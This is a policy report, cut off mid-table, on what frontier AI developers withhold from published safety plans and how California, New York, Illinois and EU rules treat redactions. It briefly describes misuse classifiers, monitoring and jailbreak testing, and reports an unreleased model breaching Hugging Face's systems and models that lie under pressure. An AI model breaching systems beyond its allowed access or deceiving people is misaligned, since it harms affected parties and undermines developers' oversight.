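# Deciding what to withhold from published AI safety and security plans

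## What is a published AI safety and security plan, and why is part of it kept back?

Frontier developers are companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They publish plans for preventing catastrophes in which someone uses a model to cause mass harm, someone steals a model, or a model acts in ways its developer cannot control. Outsiders need these plans to judge whether a company is taking enough care. But competitors and the people the company is guarding against can read the plans too, so developers leave some things out.

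### The documents

Published plans come in three main forms. A safety framework is a standing set of rules that lists the levels of danger at which a developer will act and the safeguards it promises at each level. A risk report is published periodically and contains the developer's argument for how much risk its current models pose. A system card is published with a particular model and contains the model's test results and a description of its safeguards.

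Companies use different names for these plans. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, counted twelve companies with a safety framework and listed seven names for the document, including "preparedness framework", "responsible scaling policy" and "frontier AI framework". OpenAI has two such documents. It wrote one to set its own approach to severe risks and the other, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal obligations in California and the European Union.

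Risk reports are newer. Under its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic publishes one every three to six months. Each report covers every model the company has released, plus any internal model it judges to pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than the models in earlier reports. The company must also explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risk that remains after its safeguards. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) spends more than sixty pages on one danger, models acting against their developer's intentions in high-stakes settings. System cards are instead published when models are released. OpenAI said in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) that it would keep publishing its findings on severe risks with each frontier model.

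These documents change often. Anthropic issued nine versions of its framework between September 2023 and July 2026. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its main framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). One of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI had concluded that another might have reached the company's critical threshold for cyberattack capabilities. Anyone checking whether a developer kept a promise first has to find out which version was in force at the time.

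### What a plan contains

Most plans start from risk thresholds, which describe what a model must be able to do before the developer treats it as more dangerous. OpenAI sorts biological and chemical risk into three tiers. A model in the lowest tier gives little more help than a search engine. In the middle tier, it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. In the top tier, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can itself carry out the whole process of making a biological threat once someone connects it to laboratory equipment. The severe harms in question include, by OpenAI's definition, a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

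A company is supposed to act when its model crosses a threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risks of a model that reaches the "High" threshold before releasing it. If a model reaches the "Critical" threshold, the company must also have safeguards in place during development.

Tests show only roughly whether a model has crossed a threshold. Nobody can directly test whether a model would help a stranger build a weapon, so OpenAI uses proxy tasks and decides in advance which scores would be concerning. It treats each result as a lower bound on the model's ability, because users may later get more out of the same model with better tools. When the proxy results leave doubt, it uses outside experts and red-teaming, in which people act as attackers.

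Next come the safeguards against misuse. In October 2024 Anthropic described four planned layers, which Anthropic (2026) still lists on its policy page:

- controls on who gets access to which version of a model;
- classifiers, programs that read requests and answers as they pass and block dangerous ones;
- slower monitoring after the fact, in which a cheap model scans conversations and hands suspicious ones to a stronger model;
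- a rapid response to any new jailbreak, meaning a trick that gets a model to ignore its restrictions.

Plans treat the protection of model weights separately. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever copies them has the model without any of the safeguards that run on the company's own servers. OpenAI encrypts its unreleased weights, requires several people to approve access and keeps detailed logs. Anthropic listed similar measures in 2024, along with decoys, including fake model weights, that would reveal an intruder who touched them. Anthropic could announce the decoys without making them useless, as long as it kept their location secret.

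The remaining parts concern people and procedures. Governance sections set out who makes decisions. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer approve each risk report, then pass it to the board and a separate oversight trust. Incident response sections cover what the company does when something goes wrong. OpenAI outlines the stages of its internal response plan, from detecting an incident to reporting it to the authorities, but does not reproduce the plan itself.

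### Who reads the plans

Most people learn about these documents from journalists. In August 2026, the technology site The Next Web reported that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). The source was Anthropic's own risk report, and if the company had cut that passage, the public might never have learned of the gap.

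GovAI, a research institute on AI governance, points out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that companies' plans became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Much of the case for making publication compulsory comes from Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the state's governor had requested. They argued that openness would help accountability, competition and public trust, under the motto "trust but verify".

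Customers and investors have narrower interests. A business that builds a product on someone else's model may inherit the model's operational and legal risks, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that assessments of frameworks can help the business identify them.

Outside researchers want to see the evidence itself. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that independent scientists cannot usefully help set safety standards while the companies hold nearly all the information. Cotra thinks their participation matters because they would suffer from a catastrophe like anyone else but stand to gain much less than company staff from moving fast.

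Cotra also counts the staff of rival developers among the readers. Companies learn about each other's work mainly through published documents, because sharing detailed information privately with a competitor is socially and legally difficult. Researchers at one company read another's system cards and risk reports for practical help with problems such as monitoring, but usually find too little detail to copy the methods. A developer has a commercial reason to withhold how it makes its models more capable, but withholding its safety methods may leave other companies' models less safe.

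Then there are attackers, who differ in what they want and in what they could learn from a plan.

A lone misuser wants a model's help with something harmful. The typical example in Anthropic's policy is a person with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. This person would want to know which topics the classifiers cover and what kinds of wording get past them, but has no use for the layout of a data centre.

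A criminal group is after money. It might use a model to run cyberattacks on a larger scale, or steal model weights if an easy chance came up. The most useful information for such a group would be about the company's routine operations, such as what behaviour gets an account banned, how long the company takes to react and which outside software it has been slow to update.

In *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), Anthropic describes state-sponsored attackers with "large teams devoted to bypassing our safeguards" and expects that it may one day face the best-resourced attackers in the world. These attackers might want to alter a model secretly as well as copy it. A state intelligence service has the staff and patience to combine a dull published fact, such as a supplier's name, with facts it has collected elsewhere.

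Insiders, who already work for the company or one of its contractors, learn little from a public plan about systems they use every day, but they could learn how the company monitors its own staff. In May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude sophisticated insiders, and insiders compromised by a state, from the scope of its ASL-3 security standard. By publishing the footnote, Anthropic disclosed this limit in its defences to foreign intelligence services as well as to the public.

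### Four ways of withholding

The most visible way to withhold something is a marked redaction, in which the developer removes text and shows where it did so. Anthropic promises to disclose the existence of every redaction in its public risk reports and aims to give a brief reason for each, though it warns that the reason will often be very general.

A developer can also publish a summary. OpenAI calls its *Frontier Governance Framework* the "publicly available summary" of a Safety and Security Framework that it maintains under the European rules. Readers of a summary know that a longer text exists, but they cannot see which passages were shortened or removed. Sometimes little is lost. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that its automated system for finding jailbreaks had matched or beaten the best human attempt in all 24 comparisons with its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to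 find flaws. The announcement gives the score and the time the system needed, 24 to 48 hours, but none of the winning attacks, so readers cannot verify the company's claim.

Vague wording is harder to interpret because it can conceal either a detailed plan or the lack of one. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" even for major steps such as pausing development. Some vagueness is a security measure. When Anthropic listed its planned security controls in 2024, it explained that it was keeping the description high-level so as not to weaken its defences. In other cases the company has not decided. Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough. Readers can't tell which reason applies unless the developer explains, as Anthropic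 did in both cases.

An unmarked omission is information that a developer leaves out without indicating that anything is missing. Outsiders can suspect such an omission but can seldom show it. After Anthropic reported three security incidents involving its models, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, sent the company a follow-up letter. The office asked which models and what period Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs had covered, and whether the company could now affirm that there had been no other incidents. These questions do not prove that Anthropic hid anything, but readers are left with them when a document gives a total without defining what it includes. A promise to mark redactions does not solve this problem, because it applies only to text that was written and then removed.

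Some gaps come from publication delay rather than withholding. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report described the situation as of July 15. The blogger thezvi (2026) remarked in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a month's lag would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed long.

### Four reasons for withholding

Anthropic gives four reasons for redacting a risk report: to prevent harm, to protect trade secrets, to meet a legal duty and to protect people's privacy. These cover most of the reasons any developer might give, though Anthropic says the list is not complete. In its pilot risk report a year earlier, Anthropic (2025) gave only two reasons. Some text would have directly increased the risk of misuse, and some was too commercially sensitive for any public benefit to justify publishing it.

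Each reason for withholding calls for a different test. If a developer claims to be preventing harm, the test is whether an attacker would gain from the detail. For a trade secret, it is how much a rival would gain compared with what the public would lose. Legal duty, which sounds like the firmest of the four reasons, can be partly a company's own choice. Anthropic includes contracts with third parties under it, and a company chooses which contracts to sign. Privacy is usually the easiest to satisfy, because an editor can often remove a name and keep the substance.

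In practice the reasons overlap. Suppose a developer drafts this sentence for a risk report: "A small classifier reads every message and sends the most suspicious 2% to a larger one, which we trained on 400,000 conversations written by our own model." Deleting it keeps a misuser from learning how suspicious a message must look to get a second check, and keeps a rival from learning an inexpensive way to build a good filter. The developer could truthfully mark the gap "public safety" even if its lawyers had asked for the cut on commercial grounds. It could also keep both secrets and still publish something useful, such as the share of dangerous requests that the combined system misses. Real justifications can be ambiguous too. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Anthropic's stated reason for its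 redactions was that the information "could accelerate other AI developers", which fits both a commercial interest and a concern about safety.

This raises the question of which details developers should withhold, given that a voter, a competitor and a thief may all learn from the same sentence. It also raises the question of who should check their choices, since a reader who sees only the published version cannot tell whether a deletion was justified.

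## What do the laws require developers to publish, and what may they withhold?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework. In California and New York, a developer may redact its framework for reasons such as cybersecurity and trade secrets, but it must explain the redactions. Neither state gives its officials a right to read the redacted text. By contrast, developers that follow the European Union's code of practice send regulators the full text, but the summary they publish does not have to show what they left out.

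Suppose a developer's framework says: "Alarms alert our security team whenever anyone copies model weights. In a drill last March, the alarms missed an employee who copied the weights over nineteen days." Before publishing, the developer replaces the second sentence with "One sentence removed to protect cybersecurity."

Part of this cut has a good reason, because a thief who read the original sentence would learn to copy slowly. But the cut also removes the fact that the alarms failed, which makes the remaining sentence misleading. The developer could have deleted only the mention of nineteen days and still told readers that the alarms had missed someone.

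### The bill that California's governor vetoed

California's legislature first tried to regulate frontier developers in 2024, with Senate Bill 1047. The bill would have required them to publish a "safety and security protocol", an earlier name for a safety framework. Developers could have redacted it to protect public safety, trade secrets or information that other laws made confidential. But the state's Attorney General could have asked for the unredacted protocol at any time, and so read about the failed drill without suing anyone. The public could not have obtained the Attorney General's copy through a public records request.

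Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and asked a group of experts for advice, which led to the report by Bommasani and colleagues. The legislature then wrote Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) to carry out their recommendations. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis prepared for a September 2025 hearing, calls the new bill "much narrower than its predecessor". Legislators had also narrowed SB 53 itself to meet opponents' objections. They cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. They also removed a requirement that developers publish their assessments of risks from models used inside the company.

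### What California requires developers to publish

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA's database of AI laws and policies, gives the full text of a law that requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it "approaches" ten subjects. These include its risk thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of its unreleased model weights and the risks of using its own models internally. The developer must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and a justification for the change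 within 30 days. It must also comply with the framework, so a promise in the document becomes a legal obligation.

Developers must also publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model. Smaller frontier developers need to include little more than basic facts about the model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They can put all of this in a system card instead of writing a separate document.

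### Redactions under SB 53

SB 53 lets a developer redact text when this is "necessary" to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or when another state or federal law requires it. These grounds cover most of the reasons Anthropic gives for its redactions. Privacy is not on the list, so a developer that wanted to remove an employee's name would have to rely on a privacy law or one of the other grounds.

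Whether a developer may redact something depends largely on whether the redaction is "necessary". In the invented example, the developer could have protected its security by removing only the nineteen-day figure, so it probably didn't need to delete the whole sentence. By the same reasoning, a developer could not justify redacting a fact that any attacker can already look up, since the redaction would protect nothing.

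Necessity is a weaker limit on trade-secret redactions. SB 53 does not require a developer to weigh the commercial value of a secret against the public's need to know it. A developer may therefore remove the best evidence that a safeguard fails if it cannot separate that evidence from details that would show competitors how the safeguard works, however much the failure matters to the public.

The developer must describe "the character and justification" of each redaction, but only as far as the reason for secrecy allows. It does not have to show where the redaction is or how much text it removed. "One sentence removed to protect cybersecurity" would probably be enough, and a note on the framework's last page saying that the company had removed some security information might be enough too. A better note might read, "We have removed the result of a drill on theft by employees." That would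 give a thief little help, and a journalist or legislator would know what to ask about.

The developer must keep the unredacted information for five years, but no clause in SB 53 gives an official the right to see it. The Attorney General could demand it as evidence in a lawsuit, but would first need a reason to sue, and the best reason might be in the redacted text. An employee could supply that reason, since SB 53 protects employees who work on severe risks when they report violations to the Attorney General.

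SB 53 sets no separate penalty for an unjustified redaction. But the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish a "compliant document", and a framework with unnecessary redactions would presumably not comply. The Attorney General could also invoke the law's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. In the invented example, the developer still claims that its alarms sound "whenever anyone copies model weights". The developer could argue that the claim was reasonable and made in good faith, but that would be hard to sustain after the drill.

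The $1 million fine is small, about 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that only just counts as large. Smaller frontier developers must follow the redaction rules too, but SB 53's penalty clause does not apply to them.

### What goes only to California's emergency office

Some information goes to the state and not to the public. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of its models. The office may show these summaries only to staff with a specific need to know, and the public cannot obtain them through a records request. The legislature said that disclosing this information could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

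Under this arrangement, officials see more information than the public does but less than the developer has. The office receives a summary of each assessment, but SB 53 does not entitle it to the assessment itself. If the developer left the failed drill out of its summary, the office would have nothing to check the summary against.

Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. From January 2027 the office must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report on these incidents, without naming the companies.

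SB 53 counts the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer that lost its most dangerous model to a foreign intelligence service might therefore not have to tell the office until somebody used the model to do harm. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists this limit to actual harm among the changes legislators made in response to the bill's opponents.

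### How New York's law changed

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, known as the RAISE Act, originally had stronger rules on access. The text that the legislature first passed appears in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025). It defined "appropriate redactions" as those necessary for one of five purposes:

- to protect public safety, as far as the developer could reasonably predict the risks;
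- to protect trade secrets;
- to protect the privacy of employees or customers;
- to keep back information that state or federal law makes confidential;
- to keep back information that state or federal law otherwise controls.

Cybersecurity was not a separate ground for withholding information, so the developer in the invented example would have had to argue that publishing the drill result endangered public safety. This would not have been difficult, since someone who stole a dangerous model's weights could cause great harm.

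The state's Attorney General and its division of homeland security and emergency services would have received the redacted document. If they asked, the developer would have had to show them the full version, with only the redactions required by federal law. Developers would also have had to keep records of their safety tests in enough detail for an outsider to repeat them. They would not have been allowed to knowingly make materially misleading "omissions", and that ban could have covered a sentence left out without any mark.

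None of these provisions survived. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the basis of agreed amendments. These brought it closer to California's law (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed the original article and replaced it with a new one. Both articles were due to take effect on January 1, 2027, so the original rules will never apply.

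The new article repeats California's redaction clause almost word for word. This helps public readers, because the original text did not require developers to describe or justify their redactions. The new article also removes officials' right to the full document and the ban on misleading omissions, although the Attorney General could still argue that a document missing a crucial fact is a misleading statement.

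Developers may also delete the unredacted text sooner. The original act required them to keep it until five years after they retired the model, while the amended act requires only five years in total. Suppose a company publishes a redacted framework in January 2027 and retires the model it covers in December 2033. Under the original act, it would have had to keep the full text until December 2038. If the amended act's five years start at publication, it could delete the text in January 2032, while people were still using the model.

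The amended act also lowers the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

In other respects the amended act is stricter than California's. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. They must also send the summaries on internal use to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services at least every three months, unless the office agrees to a less frequent schedule. The office can also make rules, and the act specifically lets it consider requiring developers to send in their frameworks. The act does not specify whether these would be redacted or full versions. If the office required full versions, it might recover some of the access that the amendments removed.

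The office can pass incident reports and summaries on to other government bodies without making them public. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes using an existing platform for financial regulators as a secure channel between the states. But officials in other states could see only what the developer had chosen to send to New York.

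### Illinois and the redacted audit

The Illinois General Assembly passed *Public Act 104-0538* in 2026. It closely follows California's wording on yearly reviews, changes to a framework and transparency reports. Some duties begin in January 2027, but the requirements for frameworks and audits start a year later, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The firm regards the three states' laws as a national standard in practice, because a developer of advanced models will operate in all three.

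The main addition in Illinois is an outside audit of whether a developer has complied with the law. According to the law firm McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, the developer has 30 days after receiving the auditor's report to publish a summary of the findings and a copy of the report. It may redact the copy to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must also send this redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency.

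If an auditor's report described the failed drill, the developer could therefore remove the passage before officials read it. Unlike in California, someone outside the company would know what was missing, because the auditor wrote the full version. The developer must keep that version while the model is in use and for five years afterwards, the same period that New York's original act would have required for frameworks.

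### The European Union's two versions

The European Union's AI Act regulates the most capable general-purpose models. Developers can show they comply by signing a voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Under the code's Safety and Security chapter, signatories write a framework for the company and a report on each model.

Under the code, developers give both documents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and may not redact them unless national security laws require it. They publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce severe risks. They may leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, and they do not have to mark what they leave out. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is one of these summaries.

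In the invented example, the AI Office would read about the failed drill without having to ask. A member of the public might see only the sentence about the alarms, with no sign that another sentence followed it, so European citizens have to trust the AI Office to notice the problem and act on it. Californians at least learn that the developer has removed something, but no official can tell them whether it matters.

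The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. But the fines are for breaking the AI Act, which does not itself require developers to publish their frameworks. The Commission could probably punish a company more easily for misleading the AI Office than for cutting too much from a public summary.

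The table compares the rules for a developer's own framework. It includes New York's original text, which never took effect, to show what the amendments changed.

| | New York's original text | California's SB 53 | New York as amended | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Grounds for withholding** | Public safety, trade secrets, privacy, confidentiality and other legal controls | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, compliance with other laws | Same as California | Effectiveness of safeguards, sensitive commercial information |
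| **Marking** | No duty | Developer must disclose that it made a redaction, but not where | Same as California | No duty |
| **Justification** | No duty | Required, as far as secrecy allows | Same as California | No duty |
| **How long the full text survives** | While the model is in use, plus five years | Five years | Five years | AI Office has its own copy |
| **Officials with a right to the full text** | Attorney General and homeland security division, on request | None | None, unless the new office makes a rule | AI Office, automatically |
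| **Maximum fine that could apply to an unjustified redaction** | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million, but only for breaking the AI Act |
| **Who could read about the failed drill** | Officials who asked | Nobody outside, without a lawsuit or a leak | Same as California | AI Office |

### Why a rule on redactions is not enough

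These rules, like Anthropic's promise to mark its redactions, do not cover text that a developer never wrote. A second developer whose alarms failed in the same way could write in its framework, "We maintain appropriate monitoring of access to model weights." It would then have no redactions to justify and no unredacted text to keep. Readers would learn less from this framework than from the redacted one, which at least shows that a sentence is missing.

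A company's lawyers might well prefer the vague version. A developer that writes a detailed framework must explain every redaction and risks a dispute over whether the redaction was necessary. It also risks a fine if it fails to do exactly what it promised, and a promise of "appropriate monitoring" is much harder to break than a promise to run a drill every three months. Rules meant to make developers open about their redactions can therefore encourage them to write less in the first place.

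A minimum level of detail would reduce this incentive, but California has not set one. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledged that SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". In the act's opening findings, the legislature called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" because some developers' voluntary reports had been inconsistent and insufficient. The act makes reporting mandatory but does little to standardize it. Large developers have even more discretion in the transparency report, where they have to give only "summaries" of their risk assessments and the results, and details left out of a summary don't count as redactions.

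New York's wording is slightly stronger. A framework there must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, while a California framework need only describe how the developer "approaches" it. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* treats the two states' requirements as identical, and in practice they may be, since New York's law does not define "in detail". But if New York's Attorney General sued over the sentence about "appropriate monitoring", the words "in detail" would help the state's case. In California, the developer could reply that the sentence does describe an approach, however briefly.

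There is a reasonable case for leaving the level of detail open. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026), which compares the three state laws, argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. If a legislature had listed in 2025 the exact tests developers must report, it might already have to rewrite the list. On this view, developers should describe what they do, and the public can judge them by it.

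This argument is convincing about methods but less so about results. A rule could let a developer choose its own security drills but require it to publish how many it ran and how many it failed. Such a rule would not go out of date when the alarms changed. Without one, the public may not have enough information to judge.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., November 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, treats the level of detail in frameworks as a question California still has to answer. It lists this among the early choices that will shape how the state manages AI risks for years. The study describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while empowering government bodies to verify their claims.

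The text of SB 53 seems to give officials little power to verify what developers publish. It gives them no right to the unredacted documents, and it doesn't expressly let any agency decide how detailed a framework must be. The Office of Emergency Services can make regulations, but only to let developers report incidents under an equivalent federal system. The Department of Technology can recommend changes to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but the legislature has to adopt them. California could publish guidance, and the Attorney General could bring a test case against a vague framework, but the state would probably need to amend the act to set a binding minimum level of detail.

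In August 2026 OpenAI, one of the companies that SB 53 regulates, called for the act to "be amended to expand safeguards", as Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. More safeguards would not necessarily give the public more detail or officials more access, because the legislature could add duties to the framework without changing the redaction clause.

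Other states may copy what California decides. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, says a consensus is forming around published safety frameworks and cites bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as well as the three state laws. It adds that the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, so Congress could replace California's redaction rules with stricter ones, looser ones or none.

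## How much do today's published AI plans tell their readers?

Anthropic and OpenAI publish their main safety frameworks without marked redactions, but readers learn little from them about how well the companies' safeguards work. Much of the wording is too general to check. Developers also weaken or remove promises when they revise a framework, often without telling readers which ones. Redaction rules don't cover vague wording or changes to promises between versions.

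### What five companies publish

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) allows redactions in two companion documents, the risk reports and the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which is a list of safety goals with target dates. In a note on the roadmap, Anthropic says it made cuts for reasons that include protecting intellectual property and not telling attackers too much about its current protections. All full-time employees can read the full version. The note does not give the reason for each cut, so readers cannot tell from it which passages would have helped attackers and which would have helped competitors.

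The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to meet its legal obligations, has no marked redactions. It describes three tiers of cyberattack capability in some detail, but does not say which safeguards a model in each tier needs or which tier would stop a release. OpenAI says only that it applies "appropriate safety mitigations" and will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels". The company's older, voluntary *Preparedness Framework* is more specific on this point, because it ties safeguards to thresholds. When OpenAI (2026) announced the new document, it called the older one the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law.

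In April, Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which promises stronger security against misuse of stolen models. The new standard, Security Level 2+, builds on a public scale from RAND, a research organisation, and adds protection against insiders and well-resourced attackers who do not work for a state. This tells readers what kind of thief the company is preparing for, but not where its defences are. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the higher standard but calls the new section on governance "thin" and finds that the company still relies on its own judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

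Meta also published a new version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, in April 2026. It covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. If tests suggest that a model has crossed the "high" risk threshold, Meta promises to release it only with "strong additional evidence" that its safeguards can withstand attack. A critic who thought the evidence was weak would have trouble showing that Meta had broken this promise.

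xAI's framework became harder to check in June 2026. The company had previously said that it would deploy a system only if the model was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. xAI replaced this with unspecified "risk acceptance criteria" that include a margin of safety. The old limit was lax, since a model could lie in 49% of cases and pass, but anyone with the test results could check it.

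### Two descriptions of how model weights are protected

General and specific writing are easiest to tell apart where two companies describe the same thing. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the protection of unreleased model weights in two sentences, which mention encryption, monitoring, access controls and physical security. It gives approval by several people and detailed logging only as examples of access controls, so OpenAI could drop one of them without clearly breaking the framework.

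In October 2024, Anthropic published a much longer description, which is still on its policy page. It listed security measures under seventeen headings and explained how some of them would work. No employee would have permanent, high-level access to the weights. Someone who needed access would have to use a physical authentication device, give a reason and get a colleague's approval. The access would be temporary, with as few permissions as possible. Work computers would run only approved software, and a computer that fell behind on critical updates would lose access until someone updated it.

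An independent security expert could infer from this description that a thief who stole an employee's password would still need the device and the colleague. The expert could also ask Anthropic a yes-or-no question, such as whether anyone now has permanent access. OpenAI's two sentences give the expert little basis for questions like that.

OpenAI names outside standards, including ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. Customers can ask to see the certificate. But such a certificate covers a company's general security practices and does not show that the company could stop a foreign intelligence service from copying a model.

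Anthropic called its longer list a "non-binding" description of plans, some of which it had yet to carry out. In the current policy, Anthropic refers instead to "a number of noteworthy security controls" and promises that its protections will stay at least as strong, though the details may change. Someone who reads only the policy cannot tell which of the 2024 measures are still in use.

Neither description gives any results. Both companies say they hire people to try to break in, but the descriptions do not include how often the testers succeeded or how long the company took to notice. A reader can learn what kinds of security measures the companies use, but almost nothing about how well they work.

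### How the frameworks score for detail

Stelling and colleagues found similar gaps across the industry. They scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it decides who is responsible. The researchers published all 780 scores, each with quotations and their reasoning.

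The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest for governance, where such a company would score 75% and the median was 20%.

Companies lost marks on some criteria because their plans were too vague. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and they often used words like "severe" without giving any way to measure them. Many promised to develop safeguards without specifying them in advance, and for loss of control they typically described research they hoped to do. The plans also left unclear who could make the final decision on a major step or veto it.

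The companies had written little or nothing on other criteria. Most scored close to zero on looking for dangers that nobody had yet identified. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero.

Most of these gaps seem to exist because the companies have not made the relevant decisions or prefer not to commit to them in public. Security cannot explain most of the gaps, because an attacker gains nothing by learning who may veto a release, whether a company has internal auditors, or what probability of a catastrophe its board will accept. Trade secrecy is not a convincing explanation either, because for most of the missing items at least one competitor has published something better.

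The scores don't measure how safe the companies are. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company may do more or less than it writes down. They scored whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was, and some of their scoring was subjective. They also held a young field to a demanding standard by comparing it with industries that have had decades to develop their methods. Even so, they concluded that the frameworks worked better as internal tools than as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account.

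### Promises that change without notice

Several of those frameworks are already out of date, because Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI all issued new versions in 2026. Readers who want to know what changed usually start with the company's own explanation, such as a changelog or a blog post. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) tested how much a reader could learn from these explanations.

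Zhu collected public versions of twelve developers' frameworks from company websites and the Internet Archive. The collection has 43 framework files and nine related documents, but Zhu could not retrieve three other versions known to exist. Seven developers had published more than one version. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and tracked 710 commitments from the earlier version to the later one. A commitment was any statement in which a company bound itself to do something, however weakly, so "we may consider" counted as well as "we must".

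A change was material if it altered at least one of six things:

- what the commitment covered;
- the threshold or event that triggered it;
- who had to act or take part;
- how strongly the company was bound, for example "will" or "may";
- what the company would disclose, and to whom;
- what would happen as a result.

For each material change, Zhu asked whether a reader could learn from the company's explanation alone that the commitment had changed, and in which direction. Meta passed when it loosened its rule for high-risk models, because its changelog said "High threshold measure changed from 'Do not release' to 'Deploy with mitigations.'" Microsoft passed only in part. It had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, then changed this to at least every twelve, but its changelog mentioned only "adjusting the update cadence". A reader would know that the timing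 had changed but not that the discussions could now be half as frequent.

OpenAI failed the test on outside access. In the first version of its *Preparedness Framework*, it promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" to its models for testing. The second version has only an optional clause on outside evaluation, and its changelog lists twelve changes but omits this one.

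Eight of the twelve pairs came with an explanation from the company. These eight pairs contained 392 material changes. The study's main finding is that for 252 of them (64%), readers could not tell from the explanation what had changed and in which direction. The 252 include changes that companies only partly explained, as Microsoft did. Companies gave no indication at all of 118 changes (30%).

The table shows the latest revision that Zhu traced for each of the five companies, leaving out a minor Anthropic revision.

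| Company | Revision | Company's explanation | Material changes | Not fully identified | Not mentioned at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | 2.2 to 3.0, February 2026 | Blog post | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| **OpenAI** | Beta to 2, April 2025 | Itemised changelog | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| **Google DeepMind** | 3.0 to 3.1, April 2026 | Itemised changelog | 27 | 48% | 11% |
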